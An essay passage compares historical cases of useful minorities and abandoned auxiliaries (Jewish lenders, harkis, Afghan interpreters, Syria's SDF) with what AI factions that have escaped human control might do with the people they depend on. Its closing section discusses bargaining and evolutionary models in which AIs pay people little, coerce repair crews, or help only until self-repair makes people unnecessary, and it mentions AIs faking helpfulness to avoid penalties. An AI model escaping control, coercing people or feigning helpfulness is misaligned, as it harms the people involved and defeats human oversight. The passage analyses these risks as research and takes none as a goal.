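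The main data cover 1,298 cities from 1300 to 1700. In an average century, 13% of the cities killed or expelled Jews. Before the Reformation, Protestant cities had been slightly less likely than Catholic ones to do so, but afterward their likelihood rose by 5.2 percentage points relative to Catholic cities. Almost all of this shift occurred in the cities where Jews had been moneylenders, which made up about a quarter of the sample. Elsewhere, persecution changed by about the same amount in Protestant and Catholic cities.

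That pattern makes it less likely that religious hatred alone was responsible. In his later years Martin Luther urged rulers to burn synagogues and expel Jews, whether or not they were lenders. Becker and Pascali accept that his readers may still have turned on lenders in particular, so they compare Lutheran areas with those that followed John Calvin, who was more tolerant of lending and less openly hostile to Jews. If competition mattered more than preaching, the shift should be larger in Calvinist areas. It generally was, but the difference was rarely large enough to rule out chance.

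Jews became safer in Catholic cities after the Reformation. Among cities that lived mainly by trade and had Jewish lenders before the Reformation, the share that persecuted Jews fell from about 40% to 10% where the city stayed Catholic and rose from about 30% to 40% where it became Protestant. The improvement in Catholic cities accounts for three-quarters of the change in the gap between the two groups. Persecution was declining across Germany at the time, and the loss of the Jews' advantage seems to have kept Protestant cities from sharing in that decline more than it made them more dangerous than before.

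Even rulers who needed lenders did not always keep them safe. Some expelled the Jews and invited them back a few years later. Jews often paid special taxes for protection. Becker and Pascali note that this gave rulers a reason to allow an occasional attack, so that they could demand more tax.

### Leaving, seizing and keeping others out

Jewish lenders in the Empire and Muslim traders in India both provided services that the majority needed and could not easily supply itself. Most of the Jewish communities still suffered violence, so being hard to replace was not enough to keep them safe. But the Protestant cities show that becoming easier to replace still affected their safety.

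The outcomes probably differed partly because an attacker could gain more by killing a lender than a sea trader. The lender's house and cash could be seized, and his debtors no longer had to repay him. Someone who killed a sea trader could take perhaps one cargo, but couldn't use the trader's contacts in Mecca or Basra. The lender's neighbors could profit once from his death, even if it made the town poorer in later years.

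The two groups also differed in how easily they could leave. The Indian coast had many rulers, as the Empire did, but a trader could take his ships to another port, so a ruler who wanted his business had to treat him well. In the Empire, the emperor, the archbishops and the councils were disputing the income from Jews who were already settled, and none of them could increase his share by treating the Jews better. After the massacres, many surviving Jews moved to Poland, whose king had protected his Jewish communities, but that option came too late for most of those killed. Competition between employers, or one day between AI systems that bid for human partners, helps people only if they can refuse one bidder and safely reach another.

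When people can't leave and others can seize their property, they are probably safer if one power can keep its rivals out. Finley and Koyama draw this conclusion for minorities living without the rule of law, but they also note that strong, centralized states have exterminated minorities, particularly in the 20th century. In Łódź, the Germans had no competitor for the ghetto's work, and they murdered most of the workers. A patron with sole control has more to gain from a population's future work, but the people have no other power that might take them in.

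The comparison between Germany and India is loose because one study measures massacres over two years, the other measures riots centuries later, and the two places differed in many ways besides trade. It is more useful for showing how competition could help or harm people than for estimating the size of the effect.

### Destroying a workforce or inheriting it

The same considerations affect an army deciding what to do about its enemy's workers, though here the argument rests on inference, because none of these studies looks at armies. Suppose that killing the workers at a mine is worth 10 to the attacker for the rest of the war. If the attacker wins, the same workers would be worth 40 to it afterward. If p is its chance of winning, it does better to spare them when

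40 × p > 10, or p > 25%

An attacker that expects to win therefore has a reason to spare the miners, but one that is losing has a reason to kill them while it still can. So the miners could face the most danger from their patron's rival when their patron seems to be winning. If both sides expect to win, both may spare the mine.

More rivals make this restraint less likely. If five powers each have a 20% chance of ending up with the mine, sparing the workers is worth only 8 to each power, so all five would rather kill the workers. Even a power with better odds gains nothing by holding back if it expects another to kill them. This is the overfishing problem again, except that the powers destroy the workforce to keep it from one another.

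Replaceability affects the attacker differently than it affects the patron. If the attacker could bring in its own miners after the war, the existing ones might be worth only 15 to it instead of 40, and it would need a 67% chance of winning before it spared them. The Portuguese, who reached the Indian Ocean by their own route in 1498, ruined the trade of several old ports, often by blockade. A navy could cut the Muslim traders' network even though their neighbors would have found it almost impossible to take over. The Portuguese had their own ships, so they probably had less to gain from keeping the traders in business.

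An attacker may also be able to carry the workers off, which deprives the enemy of their labor and lets the attacker use it immediately. This keeps the workers alive, at least for a time, but they may be no better off in other ways.

A rival power that wants people's work might still kill some of them to frighten the rest out of leaving, as the Viet Cong apparently did at Dak Son. The rival's interest in taking over their work protects the population as a whole better than it protects any one person, and those who changed sides first are the most likely to be killed as an example.

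If the patron is about to lose the mine and expects its enemy to put the miners to work immediately, it has a reason to take them along or kill them. The more valuable the miners are, the stronger that reason becomes.

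## What happens to useful people when the patron leaves or stops needing them?

Most patrons that give up a territory go home and leave their workers to whoever rules next.

### Paying for work after it is done

An army protects its guides because it will need them again. When it leaves, it no longer needs them, but their neighbors still know who guided it. The army's stake in the guides can disappear in a day, while the new rulers may want to punish them for decades. In the contest over a village, the chance of loss rose when the army's stake fell, and after a withdrawal the army stops defending entirely.

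Local guides can foresee being abandoned, so an army that wants to recruit them may promise to look after them later. But a guide has to do his part first, and by the time the army's turn comes, it already has everything it wanted from him. Economists call this a commitment problem. Both sides may be better off if the guide trusts the promise, but he has good reason not to, because the army gains nothing by keeping it unless breaking it would harm the army.

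Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army has promised to bring a guide and his family to safety, and that doing so would mean a loss of 20. Breaking the promise would damage its reputation and make guides harder to recruit in its next war, a loss of 40, but it sees only a 30% chance of such a war. The expected loss from breaking the promise is therefore 12, which is less than 20, so the army leaves the family behind. Now suppose that the officers who worked with the guide can make trouble for the government in parliament and the newspapers, which adds a loss of 10. The total is then 22, which is more than 20, so the family gets its visas. Neither pressure would have been enough alone, so a small change in the patron's domestic politics can decide whether the people who helped it are rescued.

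Keeping the promise also costs more when it covers more people, but breaking it may not be any more embarrassing. If an army has 50 guides, their officers know them by name and a plane or two can carry them all. An army that has recruited 100,000 militiamen would have to find homes for as many people as live in a large city, counting the men's families.

The danger also depends on who takes over. Kikuyu loyalists did well after the British left Kenya because their own side kept power, whereas in Algeria the enemies of France's auxiliaries won.

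### The harkis

France fought the National Liberation Front (FLN) from 1954 to 1962 to keep Algeria. It moved some of its regular Algerian units abroad because of desertions and small mutinies, and partly replaced them with village militias. Their members were called harkis, from an Arabic word for a war party. They first defended their own villages, and from 1956 they increasingly fought alongside the French army. Many had only shotguns or antique rifles, but they knew the country.

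Most harkis seem to have joined the French side for a steady wage in districts with little other work, or to protect their families and property. Some wanted revenge on the FLN for killing their relatives, and others had deserted from it, not always by choice. Few of these reasons depended on what France would do for them after the war.

A report to the United Nations in March 1962 put the number of pro-French Muslims at 263,000. About 78,000 were harkis or members of a similar district police force, and 60,000 belonged to village self-defense groups. Another 60,000 were regular soldiers or conscripts, 15,000 served in mobile commando groups, and 50,000 were others, including officials and veterans. By one French general's estimate, the FLN had at most 50,000 members under arms in 1961, far fewer than the number of Algerians France relied on.

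The Évian Accords, which France and the FLN signed that same month, brought a ceasefire and guaranteed that nobody would suffer reprisals for what they had done in the war. The French army then took back its weapons from the harkis. The harkis could enlist as regular soldiers only if they were single and within certain age limits, which ruled out most of them. Many took a discharge payment and went home.

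The government did not want the harkis in France. President Charles de Gaulle regarded them as soldiers of fortune and wanted to discharge them as soon as possible. That spring Louis Joxe, the minister responsible for Algeria, ordered officers to stop bringing harkis across the Mediterranean on their own initiative, and announced that France would send back any who arrived outside the official plan. About 90,000 harkis and family members reached France, some through official channels and some with the help of officers who disobeyed.

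France still had a large army in Algeria when the country became independent in July 1962, but its troops generally had orders not to intervene. Over the following months, FLN members and crowds killed former harkis, often after torturing them, and sometimes killed their wives and children. The new authorities sent others to clear the minefields along the border, where hundreds died. Many Algerians had joined the FLN only after the ceasefire, and some of them may have attacked harkis to prove their loyalty.

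Estimates of the dead range from about 10,000 to 150,000. The lowest comes from a French newspaper report of November 1962, before the killing had ended. The highest is based largely on a French official's report on the district of Akbou, in Kabylia, which others scaled up to all of Algeria. The historian Charles-Robert Ageron and others objected that one district is a poor guide to the rest. Rival FLN factions were fighting for power that summer, so no government was keeping records of deaths. Writers also disagree about whether to count only the harkis proper or everyone who had sided with France, and their families.

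A toll of 150,000 deaths would equal more than half of the people counted in the UN report. It may include dependents whom the report didn't count, but it still seems too high. The common estimate of at least 30,000 is more plausible, though the evidence doesn't rule out a lower number. Even 10,000 deaths would mean one for every 26 people in the UN count, within a year or so of a signed guarantee that nobody would harm them.

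The danger varied among those who had served France. Muslim volunteers in the regular army who took their discharge and stayed in Algeria suffered reprisals only occasionally, and some leaders of the new republic had served in the French army. Harkis had often fought close to home, where people knew which houses they had searched, and this may have endangered them more than having worn a French uniform.

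Many of the families who reached France went to camps behind barbed wire, such as Rivesaltes near Perpignan, or to forest hamlets of about 30 families where the men maintained the woods. Some stayed in camps into the 1970s. Official recognition took decades. President Jacques Chirac created a national day for the harkis in 2001, Nicolas Sarkozy accepted France's responsibility for abandoning them in 2012, and Emmanuel Macron asked their forgiveness in 2021. A 2022 law offered former camp residents compensation based on how long they had lived there. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights found that France had paid former residents of one camp, Bias, too little.

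Algerians have remembered what the harkis did for just as long. In Algeria's civil war of the 1990s, Islamist insurgents called government policemen and soldiers "harkis" as an insult. Harkis living in France could not return to Algeria even to visit the relatives they had left behind.

### Interpreters, soldiers and officials in Afghanistan

Afghans who helped the United States and its allies between 2001 and 2021 had different employers. Interpreters usually worked directly for the foreign forces. Soldiers and police worked for the Afghan government, which depended on American money and air support. Officials, judges and prosecutors ran that government, and some had put Taliban members in prison.

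Most of those killed were soldiers and police. The war killed roughly 66,000 of them, mainly in combat. No One Left Behind, an American group that helps interpreters, has counted about 300 interpreters and relatives killed since 2014 because of the interpreters' work. There were far fewer interpreters than soldiers and nobody kept a full count, so these totals don't show which job was more dangerous. But soldiers had rifles and a unit around them, which interpreters on leave did not.

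The United States made its clearest legal commitment to the Afghans it had employed directly, such as interpreters. In 2009 Congress created a special visa for Afghans who had worked for the US government. Afghan soldiers had done more of the fighting, but the visa generally excluded them because their employer was the Afghan state.

In August 2021 the Taliban took Kabul while the Americans were still leaving. The US military flew about 124,000 people out of a single airport, but it was choosing passengers from a crowd, and many visa applicants never got through the gates. The Taliban announced an amnesty for everyone who had worked with the former government or foreign forces.

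UNAMA, the UN mission in Afghanistan, publishes quarterly counts of abuses against former officials and former members of the security forces. Its 2025 figures are in KabulNow's *UN Documents Killing of Seven Former ANDSF Members in Afghanistan* (2025) and *UN Says Taliban Continue Arbitrary Arrests and Killings of Former Officials* (2025), and in UNAMA's *Update on the human rights situation in Afghanistan* (2026), which covers the end of that year. Its 2026 figures are in KabulNow's *At Least 5 Former Security Personnel Killed in Afghanistan in Three Months* (2026), Afghanistan International's *Former Afghan Security Personnel Still Face Killings And Torture, Says UN* (2026) and AOP News' *Four Former Afghan Security Personnel Killed, 14 Detained, Says UN* (2026).

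| Period | Killings | Arbitrary arrests and detentions |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 7 | 8 |
| July–September 2025 | 14 | 21 |
| October–December 2025 | 14 | 28 |
| January–March 2026 | 5 | 23 |
| April–June 2026 | 8 | 29 |
| July–September 2026 | 4 | 14 |

Killings have fallen since the end of 2025, but arrests stayed high until the summer of 2026. The UN has documented at least 276 killings and 664 arrests of such people since the takeover, according to UA.News' *US court temporarily blocks deportation of Afghans to Afghanistan and Pakistan*, which relays a BBC report. The human rights group Rawadari also counts the wounded, and Amu TV's *80 former officials killed or wounded in Afghanistan last year* (2026) gives the group's totals as 83 in 2023, 91 in 2024 and 80 in 2025. Rawadari warns that pressure on witnesses may be hiding the true scale.

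If 250,000 former soldiers and police had remained in the country, 276 killings would be about one for every 900. The total would match even the lowest estimate for Algeria only if investigators had missed about 35 deaths for each one they recorded. The Taliban came to power with a single command, unlike the FLN in 1962, so their leaders may have been better able to restrain their fighters. Many of those in the most danger may also have already fled or gone into hiding, which would make the low count weaker evidence of the amnesty's effect.

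People who come back seem to be at particular risk. UNAMA recorded that unknown attackers killed two men in separate incidents in one district of Parwan province on 9 December 2025. One was a former interior ministry official and the other was the cousin of a former deputy police chief, and both had recently returned from Iran. Afghan Paper's *قتل و بازداشت نظامیان پیشین همچنان ادامه دارد* (2026) reports that in July 2026 gunmen in Khost shot a former member of the Khost Protection Force while he was out with his family. He had come home from the United States ten days earlier.

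His unit was a CIA-backed militia with a reputation for abusing civilians. A Taliban spokesman blamed a "personal dispute", according to Afghanistan International's *Taliban Confirms Former Khost Protection Force Member Killed After Returning From US* (2026). That may be an excuse, but it may also be true, since a man who raided houses for the CIA could easily have made personal enemies. An amnesty gives such a person little protection if the authorities cannot or will not punish private revenge.

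The UN's figures mostly cover soldiers, police and officials. An interpreter who never held a government post may not appear in them, so they can't be used to test the Taliban's claim that such people can return safely. The Taliban also reject UNAMA's findings more generally. Their spokesman accused UNAMA of propaganda after its report on the summer of 2026, according to Outlook India's *What Did UNAMA’s Afghanistan Rights Report Find* (2026).

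### From resettlement to deportation

For several years after 2021, the United States kept a good part of its promise. More than 190,000 Afghans settled there under a program that President Joe Biden had started (Geo News, 2026). President Donald Trump then dismantled the wider refugee program. In late 2025, an Afghan who had worked with US intelligence shot two National Guard soldiers in Washington, killing one. Trump responded by halting the processing of Afghan cases, which closed the route for thousands of people who had nothing to do with the shooting.

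The halt stranded Afghans at Camp As Sayliyah, a former American base in Qatar where they had been waiting for permission to enter the United States. In April 2026 more than 1,100 people were living there, over 400 of them children. AfghanEvac, a group that helps former Afghan allies, said that Washington had offered them a choice between the Democratic Republic of Congo, which was at war, and going home. The Taliban invited them to return "with full confidence". The State Department argued that moving them to a third country would give them a safe new life and protect Americans.

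By the end of September, 1,039 Afghans remained, and the United States had postponed closing the camp in Qatar by nine months, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *US extends Qatar camp operation for 9 months* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. VOA's *US seeks options to relocate Afghans in Qatar camp* notes that the State Department would not confirm the extension but said it was still looking for other countries to take the Afghans. Some residents had worked for the US government, and others are relatives of American military personnel.

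Afghans who had already reached the United States were not secure either. The government ended the temporary protection that had let many of them stay, and Truthout's *ICE Cancels Deportation Flights for Afghan War Refugees* says about 8,000 are at risk of deportation to Afghanistan. It also reports that Mohammad Nazeer Paktiawal, who had fought beside American troops in the Afghan special forces, died in March 2026 soon after immigration officers arrested him in Texas. His family said they had begged the officers to give him his asthma inhaler.

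In the autumn the US government planned to fly between 150 and 200 Afghans home through Pakistan. According to AfghanEvac, they included relatives of people who had helped the US military. On 3 November a federal judge in New York barred the government from sending any Afghans to Afghanistan or Pakistan that week (The Straits Times, *US federal court blocks Afghan deportation plan*, 2026). Three days later Pakistan said it was still considering the American proposal (Arab News, *Pakistan says deportation of Afghans from US ‘under consideration’*). The flights had not resumed when the BBC published a report relayed by UA.News, and the detainees still did not know what would happen to them.

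One of those facing removal was a former police officer whom the BBC called Ali. A judge had rejected his asylum claim, and his appeal had failed. He had served a government that the United States created and paid for, but he could still be sent back to the people it had fought.

### Syria's Kurdish-led forces

France and the United States abandoned most of their auxiliaries as they withdrew. In Syria, the United States stopped supporting its main local partner while it still had troops there.

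The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a mostly Kurdish-led alliance, did most of the ground fighting against the Islamic State in north-eastern Syria, with American air support and weapons. The SDF says it lost about 11,000 fighters. After it took the Islamic State's last territory in 2019, it continued to guard thousands of captured fighters and tens of thousands of their relatives.

In October 2019 Trump pulled American soldiers back from part of Syria's border with Turkey. Turkey, which regards the SDF's Kurdish fighters as terrorists, then attacked. The SDF lost a strip of land but kept most of its territory. The United States still needed someone to hunt the Islamic State's remaining cells and guard its captured members, and it left several hundred soldiers in Syria to work with the SDF.

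By January 2026 the United States had another possible partner against the Islamic State. Rebels had overthrown Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government in Damascus had joined the American-led coalition against the Islamic State in November 2025. In January its army drove the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) out of much of the north-east, including Raqqa, and American forces did not stop it. On 20 January the American envoy, Tom Barrack, said that the SDF's original purpose as the main ground force against the Islamic State had largely expired, because Damascus was now willing and able to take over. The next day the Americans began moving Islamic State prisoners from Syria to Iraq, which removed much of the SDF's remaining usefulness as a jailer.

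The patron replaced the SDF with the SDF's rival, even though the SDF had not become worse at its work. A patron that hires a substitute from elsewhere may only neglect its old client. This patron had a reason not to defend the SDF, since doing so would have meant fighting its new partner.

But a patron that stays can still help a client it no longer needs. American diplomats pressed both sides to stop fighting, and at the end of January the SDF agreed to join the national army in stages, with some of its fighters serving in their own brigades. The Syrian government wanted American goodwill and sanctions relief, so the United States could ask for restraint without sending troops. De Gaulle's government had less influence over the FLN and did little with what it had.

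American troops began handing over bases in Syria within weeks, so their withdrawal overlapped with the loss of American interest in the SDF. But the SDF lost its territory while the United States still had the means to defend it, which suggests that the loss of interest did more harm than the later loss of soldiers. It is still unclear how safe former SDF members and their families will be under Damascus.

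### What has made patrons keep their word

Fear for its reputation, the most obvious reason for a patron to keep a promise, seems to have been a weak one. The United States helped Iraqi Kurds to rebel in the early 1970s and dropped them in 1975, when Iran made a deal with Iraq. Syrian Kurds still accepted American help 40 years later, when the Islamic State was besieging their towns. People who urgently need a wage or a defender can rarely refuse a patron because of how it treated someone else. If a patron loses few recruits by breaking its promises, it has little reason to worry about breaking them.

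Soldiers who served beside local people have been more reliable. The French officers who smuggled harkis out of Algeria risked their careers, and in the United States, veterans have been among the most persistent campaigners for Afghan interpreters. AfghanEvac credited veterans, advocates and 66 members of Congress with stopping the November flight. The group has an interest in saying so, and the government told the court it had no flight planned for that week, so it is hard to know how much the campaign achieved. Such pressure works best for people whom a foreign officer remembers. An interpreter who spent a year with one platoon may have 30 Americans willing to write letters for him, while a policeman in a provincial town probably has none.

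Legal rights can last after a patron's gratitude or embarrassment has faded. The visa that Congress created in 2009 gave Afghans a claim they could pursue long after their old units had gone home. But courts help most once a person is inside the patron's country. The New York judge could stop a flight from leaving, but American courts have not brought the people in Qatar to the United States. In 2018 France's highest administrative court held the state liable for conditions in the harki camps, but it ruled that no court could judge the decision to leave other harkis in Algeria, because it concerned foreign relations.

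Governments can also comply with a ruling without doing what its beneficiaries hoped. An American judge had barred the United States from deporting a young Afghan to Afghanistan because the Taliban might persecute him. His brothers had worked with US forces, and the Taliban had threatened the family. In August 2026 the United States sent him to the Central African Republic instead, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration deports relative of Afghans who helped US military* (2026).

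Clients are safest if they leave while the patron still needs their cooperation and controls the airport. France, perhaps with the harkis in mind, began flying its Afghan employees and their families out in May 2021, three months before Kabul fell. The American airlift for visa applicants started only at the end of July and had moved about 2,000 people before the Taliban arrived.

Patrons have a reason to wait, though. An early evacuation removes people who are still useful and leads everyone else to think the patron expects its side to lose. Biden said afterward that the Afghan government had discouraged a mass evacuation because it feared a crisis of confidence. He had an interest in sharing the blame, but the fear was reasonable, since Afghan soldiers who saw the interpreters leaving might have stopped fighting sooner. But if a patron waits until its clients' departure can do no more damage,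 it may be too late to get them out.

Giving the interpreter a visa in advance would avoid much of this, since he could keep working and leave when he judged it necessary, without having to trust the patron. But he might leave at once, which is presumably why the American program required at least a year of service and then made applicants wait for approval.

Any such scheme also requires the patron to keep a list of the people who worked for it. In February 2022 a British defense official accidentally sent out a spreadsheet with the details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. The government learned of the leak in 2023, secretly began moving some of the applicants to Britain, and used a court order to keep the leak from the public until July 2025. A review it commissioned concluded that being on the list was unlikely to be enough on its own to make someone a target,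 partly because the Taliban had already inherited many of the former government's records.

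## How far would AI factions need people, and would that need protect them?

AI systems that had escaped human control would need people until machines could do the same work, whereas an army stops needing its interpreters when it goes home. No AI faction exists, so the evidence on how long AI systems would need people, and on whether that need would keep anyone alive, comes from today's supply chains, two mathematical models and some informed speculation.

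### The work behind a data center

In late 2026, AI systems can do a lot of computer work, but people still do most of the physical work that keeps those systems running. Technicians replace failed chips, power station crews keep the electricity on, and builders and electricians put up new data centers. Miners dig the copper for the cables, and drivers and sailors move it. If all these people stopped working, many data centers would probably lose power within weeks as power stations ran short of fuel or broke down.

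Machines have taken over some of this work. Mining companies in Western Australia run driverless trucks, and in modern chip plants overhead carriers move silicon wafers between machines. But the trucks follow mapped roads and the carriers follow rails, and when one breaks down, a person repairs it. Repair is harder to automate because each fault is a little different and often in a cramped place that wasn't designed for a robot.

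Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes watching for an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks this is plausibly five to ten years away (2031 to 2036). The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. In their debate, they discussed the shortcomings of today's humanoid robots and the problem of tacit knowledge, which workers have never written down. For example, an experienced technician may know how a pump sounds shortly before it fails. An AI can't learn that sound from a manual, although it might learn it if it had enough microphones.

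How much an AI needs people also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose 2% of its chips fail each month and nobody makes new ones. It would still have 78% of them after a year, but only 30% after five years. A faction that expected to win a war within a year could therefore do without chip makers, though it would still need people to keep the power on. Chip makers might be safer with a faction that planned for decades, just as villagers seem to have been safer with an army that expected to stay.

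Few people do the most valuable work. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Their engineers took years to train, and an AI faction that lost them could not quickly find others. It could replace truck drivers much more easily. Even a chip plant employs more people than the AI would need, because AI could probably take over the accounts and the purchasing. It might need only the people who can repair the machines.

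The engineers an AI faction relied on would need food, doctors and clean water, and eventually somebody would have to raise and teach their replacements. A faction that planned for 30 years might therefore need whole towns with schools, while one that planned for three might need only the engineers and enough farmers to feed them. In either case, data centers could run for some time without the work of most of the world's people, so even an AI's total dependence on human work could protect very few of them.

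### What an indifferent AI would pay

In Mohseni's November 2026 bargaining model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. If people get at least a share x̄, they can keep working and the AI is fully productive. If they get less, the AI produces only θ times as much from the same resources, where θ is its independence. A second threshold, x_h, is the share people need to live as well as they did before AI.

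Take an AI that cares nothing for people. If it gives them a share x, it keeps 1 − x and produces that fraction of its maximum. Without them, it would keep everything but produce only θ. Employing people therefore pays only while 1 − x is greater than θ, so the most the AI would give them is 1 − θ. That has to exceed both x̄, or the work stops, and x_h, or people are no better off than before. Exchange can leave both sides better off only if

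θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that x̄ is 0.1 and x_h is 0.2. The limit is then 0.8.

| AI independence (θ) | Most the AI would pay | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Both sides can gain |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | People may keep working but live worse than before AI |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | The AI does without them |

The condition doesn't depend on how powerful the AI is, so a very powerful AI could still depend heavily on human electricians. If it becomes a thousand times more capable, its output grows a thousandfold both with and without people, so it will give up the same fraction as before.

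But an AI doesn't have to give people the most it would be willing to give. If it is a much stronger bargainer, it offers only x̄, the share that keeps the work going, or slightly more if people would do better by refusing. In the example, it gives them 0.1 even when it depends on them completely, and they live worse than they did before AI. They accept because refusing wouldn't return them to life before AI. The AI would still be there, and it may have taken their land and energy or be able to harm them.

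Bargaining strength matters a lot in Mohseni's calculations. In one illustrative future, where the AI becomes both more independent and better at bargaining, the limit on independence is 0.67, but exchange stops keeping people at their old standard of living at only about 0.34. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62% of them, some deal would have left both sides better off, but they reached one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

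The outlook for people improves if AI makes resources more productive in human hands. In Mohseni's formula, x_h, which is what people need to match their old lives, is 0.2 when each unit of resources is five times as productive as before AI, and 0.05 when it is 20 times as productive. In the 20-times case, with an x̄ of 0.1, even the least generous AI would have to give people twice what they need, as long as its independence stayed below 0.9. Economic growth could make the minimum needed to maintain a workforce generous by today's standards.

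However, the AI in the basic model gives a share of resources to people as a single group, and the model doesn't specify who gets it. The AI could spend all of x̄ on the useful people, much as the Germans in Łódź fed the workers and deported their children.

People also have leverage from the damage they could do if talks failed. If they could destroy a fifth of what the AI is able to produce, they could in principle demand that much from it even after it had stopped needing their work. Mohseni points out that this wouldn't be a mutually beneficial relationship, because the AI would be better off without them. It would also have a strong reason to take away their means of sabotage. The share of its output that people could destroy would probably shrink as the AI became more capable.

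The model covers only conflict between people and the AI they bargain with. It doesn't include a second AI that might bomb a chip plant to stop the first from using it. We can therefore learn something from the model about the protection effect, but nothing about the targeting effect.

### When AIs compete for workers, and workers for AIs

Mohseni does allow several AIs to bid for the same people. Each will offer up to 1 − θ, the full value of people's work, because at that point winning is worth no more than working alone. With an independence (θ) of 0.3, two AIs would bid the human share up to 0.7, even if a single AI could have offered only 0.1. With an independence of 0.85, they would stop at 0.15, which in the example is still too little to match life before AI, because competition doesn't make people's work more valuable.

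This result assumes peaceful competition, in which people choose one bidder and the loser does without them. AI factions at war might not let people choose, and a losing faction might not accept doing without them. AIs that are copies of one model, or that one developer runs, might also agree to bargain as a single buyer.

Competition among people has the opposite effect, because identical groups undercut one another in Mohseni's model. An AI might be unable to run for a day without electricians and still pay each town's electricians almost nothing, because it could hire electricians from the next town instead.

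The few people who can't be undercut do much better. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays better off than before AI until independence reaches about 0.92, even if the AI puts no weight on human welfare. For the other 95% to do as well when independence is only 0.5, the AI has to put a weight of 0.81 on human welfare, where 0 is indifference and 1 means it wants nothing else.

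That gap depends partly on Mohseni's other assumptions, that the majority bargains less well and has more to lose from a conflict. If the majority bargained as well as the elite and had no more to lose, it would need no goodwill from the AI at an independence of 0.5. The assumptions are still reasonable, since people who are easy to replace usually bargain badly. If they hold, the population could be better off on average while most of its members were worse off, and how the elite treated everyone else would then matter a great deal.

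Factions that treat people well may also lose ground to factions that don't. Mohseni considers AIs that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If one kind leaves people 10% of its resources and another leaves them nothing, the second kind grows faster unless something penalizes it. If it loses half its resources each time it is caught, it stops spreading only if it is caught more than 20% of the time. Developers and regulators might manage to catch it that often today. In a war between AI factions, it is hard to see who would catch and penalize it, except perhaps workers who could defect to a kinder employer.

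### Helping people as insurance

An AI population might come to help the people it depends on without ever bargaining with them. Lo and Zhao's model, also from November 2026, treats AI systems as something like a species. Developers copy the successful ones and drop the others, so behavior that leads to more copies becomes more common, whatever the AIs want.

An AI that helps people uses resources it could have used to spread. In return, healthier and richer people can support more AI, but selfish AIs benefit from that prosperity as much as helpful ones do, so the helpful ones need some advantage of their own.

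In the model, that advantage comes from breakdowns. AIs that share software and data centers can all fail together. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem, and one fault could have stopped them all. After a failure like that, an AI may depend on people to restore it. If people restore only the AIs that have been helpful, then being helpful is a slight disadvantage in normal times and a large benefit in a disaster. A family of AIs that never helps anyone may spread fastest for years and then be wiped out by a single failure.

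Let p be the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and deployment, and c the fraction of its resources that an AI spends on helping. People restore a helpful AI with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how well they tell the two apart. Let h be how good the AIs are at restoring themselves, as a fraction of how good people are at it. The share of helpful behavior that spreads best is

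p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

or zero if the result is negative. With a 5% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping, the formula gives these results.

| Chance that people restore a helpful AI (s) | Self-repair compared with human repair (h) | Share of helpful behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0 | 45% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 25% | 26% |
| 100% | 53% or more | 0 |

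Helpful behavior requires that AIs need human repair and that people are good at giving it to the right AIs. Lo and Zhao show that if either condition fails completely, the other can't make up for it. In the example, helpful behavior disappears once AIs are about half as good at repair as people are, well short of full independence.

The change could also be sudden. If AIs can devote resources to learning to repair themselves, their best strategy is to devote none while helping people protects them better for the same resources, and to stop helping altogether once self-repair protects them better. They might therefore behave well for years and then stop helping with little warning. Growth in the number of AIs can have a similar effect without any new technology, because the same repair crews have more machines to look after and each AI can count on less help.

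People may also stop choosing carefully which AIs to repair. Finding out which AIs are helpful takes time and money, and everyone benefits from the result, including people who repair AIs without checking. If the benefits are shared equally, careful people do worse than careless ones, and careful repair dies out. Punishing selfish AIs is not a simple substitute. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, genuine helpfulness spreads best only when the penalty takes between about 12% and 56% of a selfish AI's growth. A lighter penalty leaves selfishness advantageous, while a heavier one gives AIs a reason to fake helpfulness.

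An AI population that gives people some help may still not help them enough to survive, because its selfish activity also does harm. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations in which people started with little capacity to repair AIs but could build it up as their numbers grew. The simulations differed only in when the AIs broke down. In 52% of them, helpful behavior reached the level people needed within ten human generations. Early breakdowns tended to help, because they slowed the AIs down while people's numbers and repair capacity were still growing.

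The most reassuring result is that, under the model's assumptions, AIs that can't restore themselves at all can't drive the human population to zero. As people die, fewer are left to repair the AIs, so the AIs collapse at the next few failures and people recover. This is the strongest version of the idea that dependence protects people. But in the simulation that illustrates it, the human population still shrinks before it recovers, and this may happen repeatedly, with a great many deaths.

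Two features of this model seem especially doubtful for AI factions. A cycle of training and deployment lasts three months to a year, so a 5% chance of failure per cycle means one failure every 5 to 20 years on average. A war could end before any failure made a faction need people's help. The model also requires that people be free to refuse. A repair crew under guard restores whichever AI controls the guards, so the need for repairs gives no AI a reason to be kind. An AI that rules by fear can depend on people as much as one that rules by kindness, but only the kind one would benefit from the crew's ability to choose.

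### Governments that need taxpayers

Those models involve AIs that already have goals of their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about governments and economies that people still nominally run. It argues that these institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which is partly why they built schools and extended the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order to shoot their neighbors. Companies make what people want because people earn wages and spend them. In the United States, labor receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

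If AI did the work, paid the taxes and policed the streets, a government would lose less by neglecting people than it does now. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its citizens and can more easily ignore them. This could happen without any AI plotting against anyone.

The oil states are a mixed precedent. Citizens of the rich Gulf monarchies have little say in how their countries are run, but many have free health care and comfortable government jobs. The migrants who do most of the private-sector work are much worse off, although the economy needs them more. They are easy to replace, and they don't belong to the group the rulers want to keep content. Evidently, being wanted as a supporter or fellow citizen can benefit people more than being wanted as a worker.

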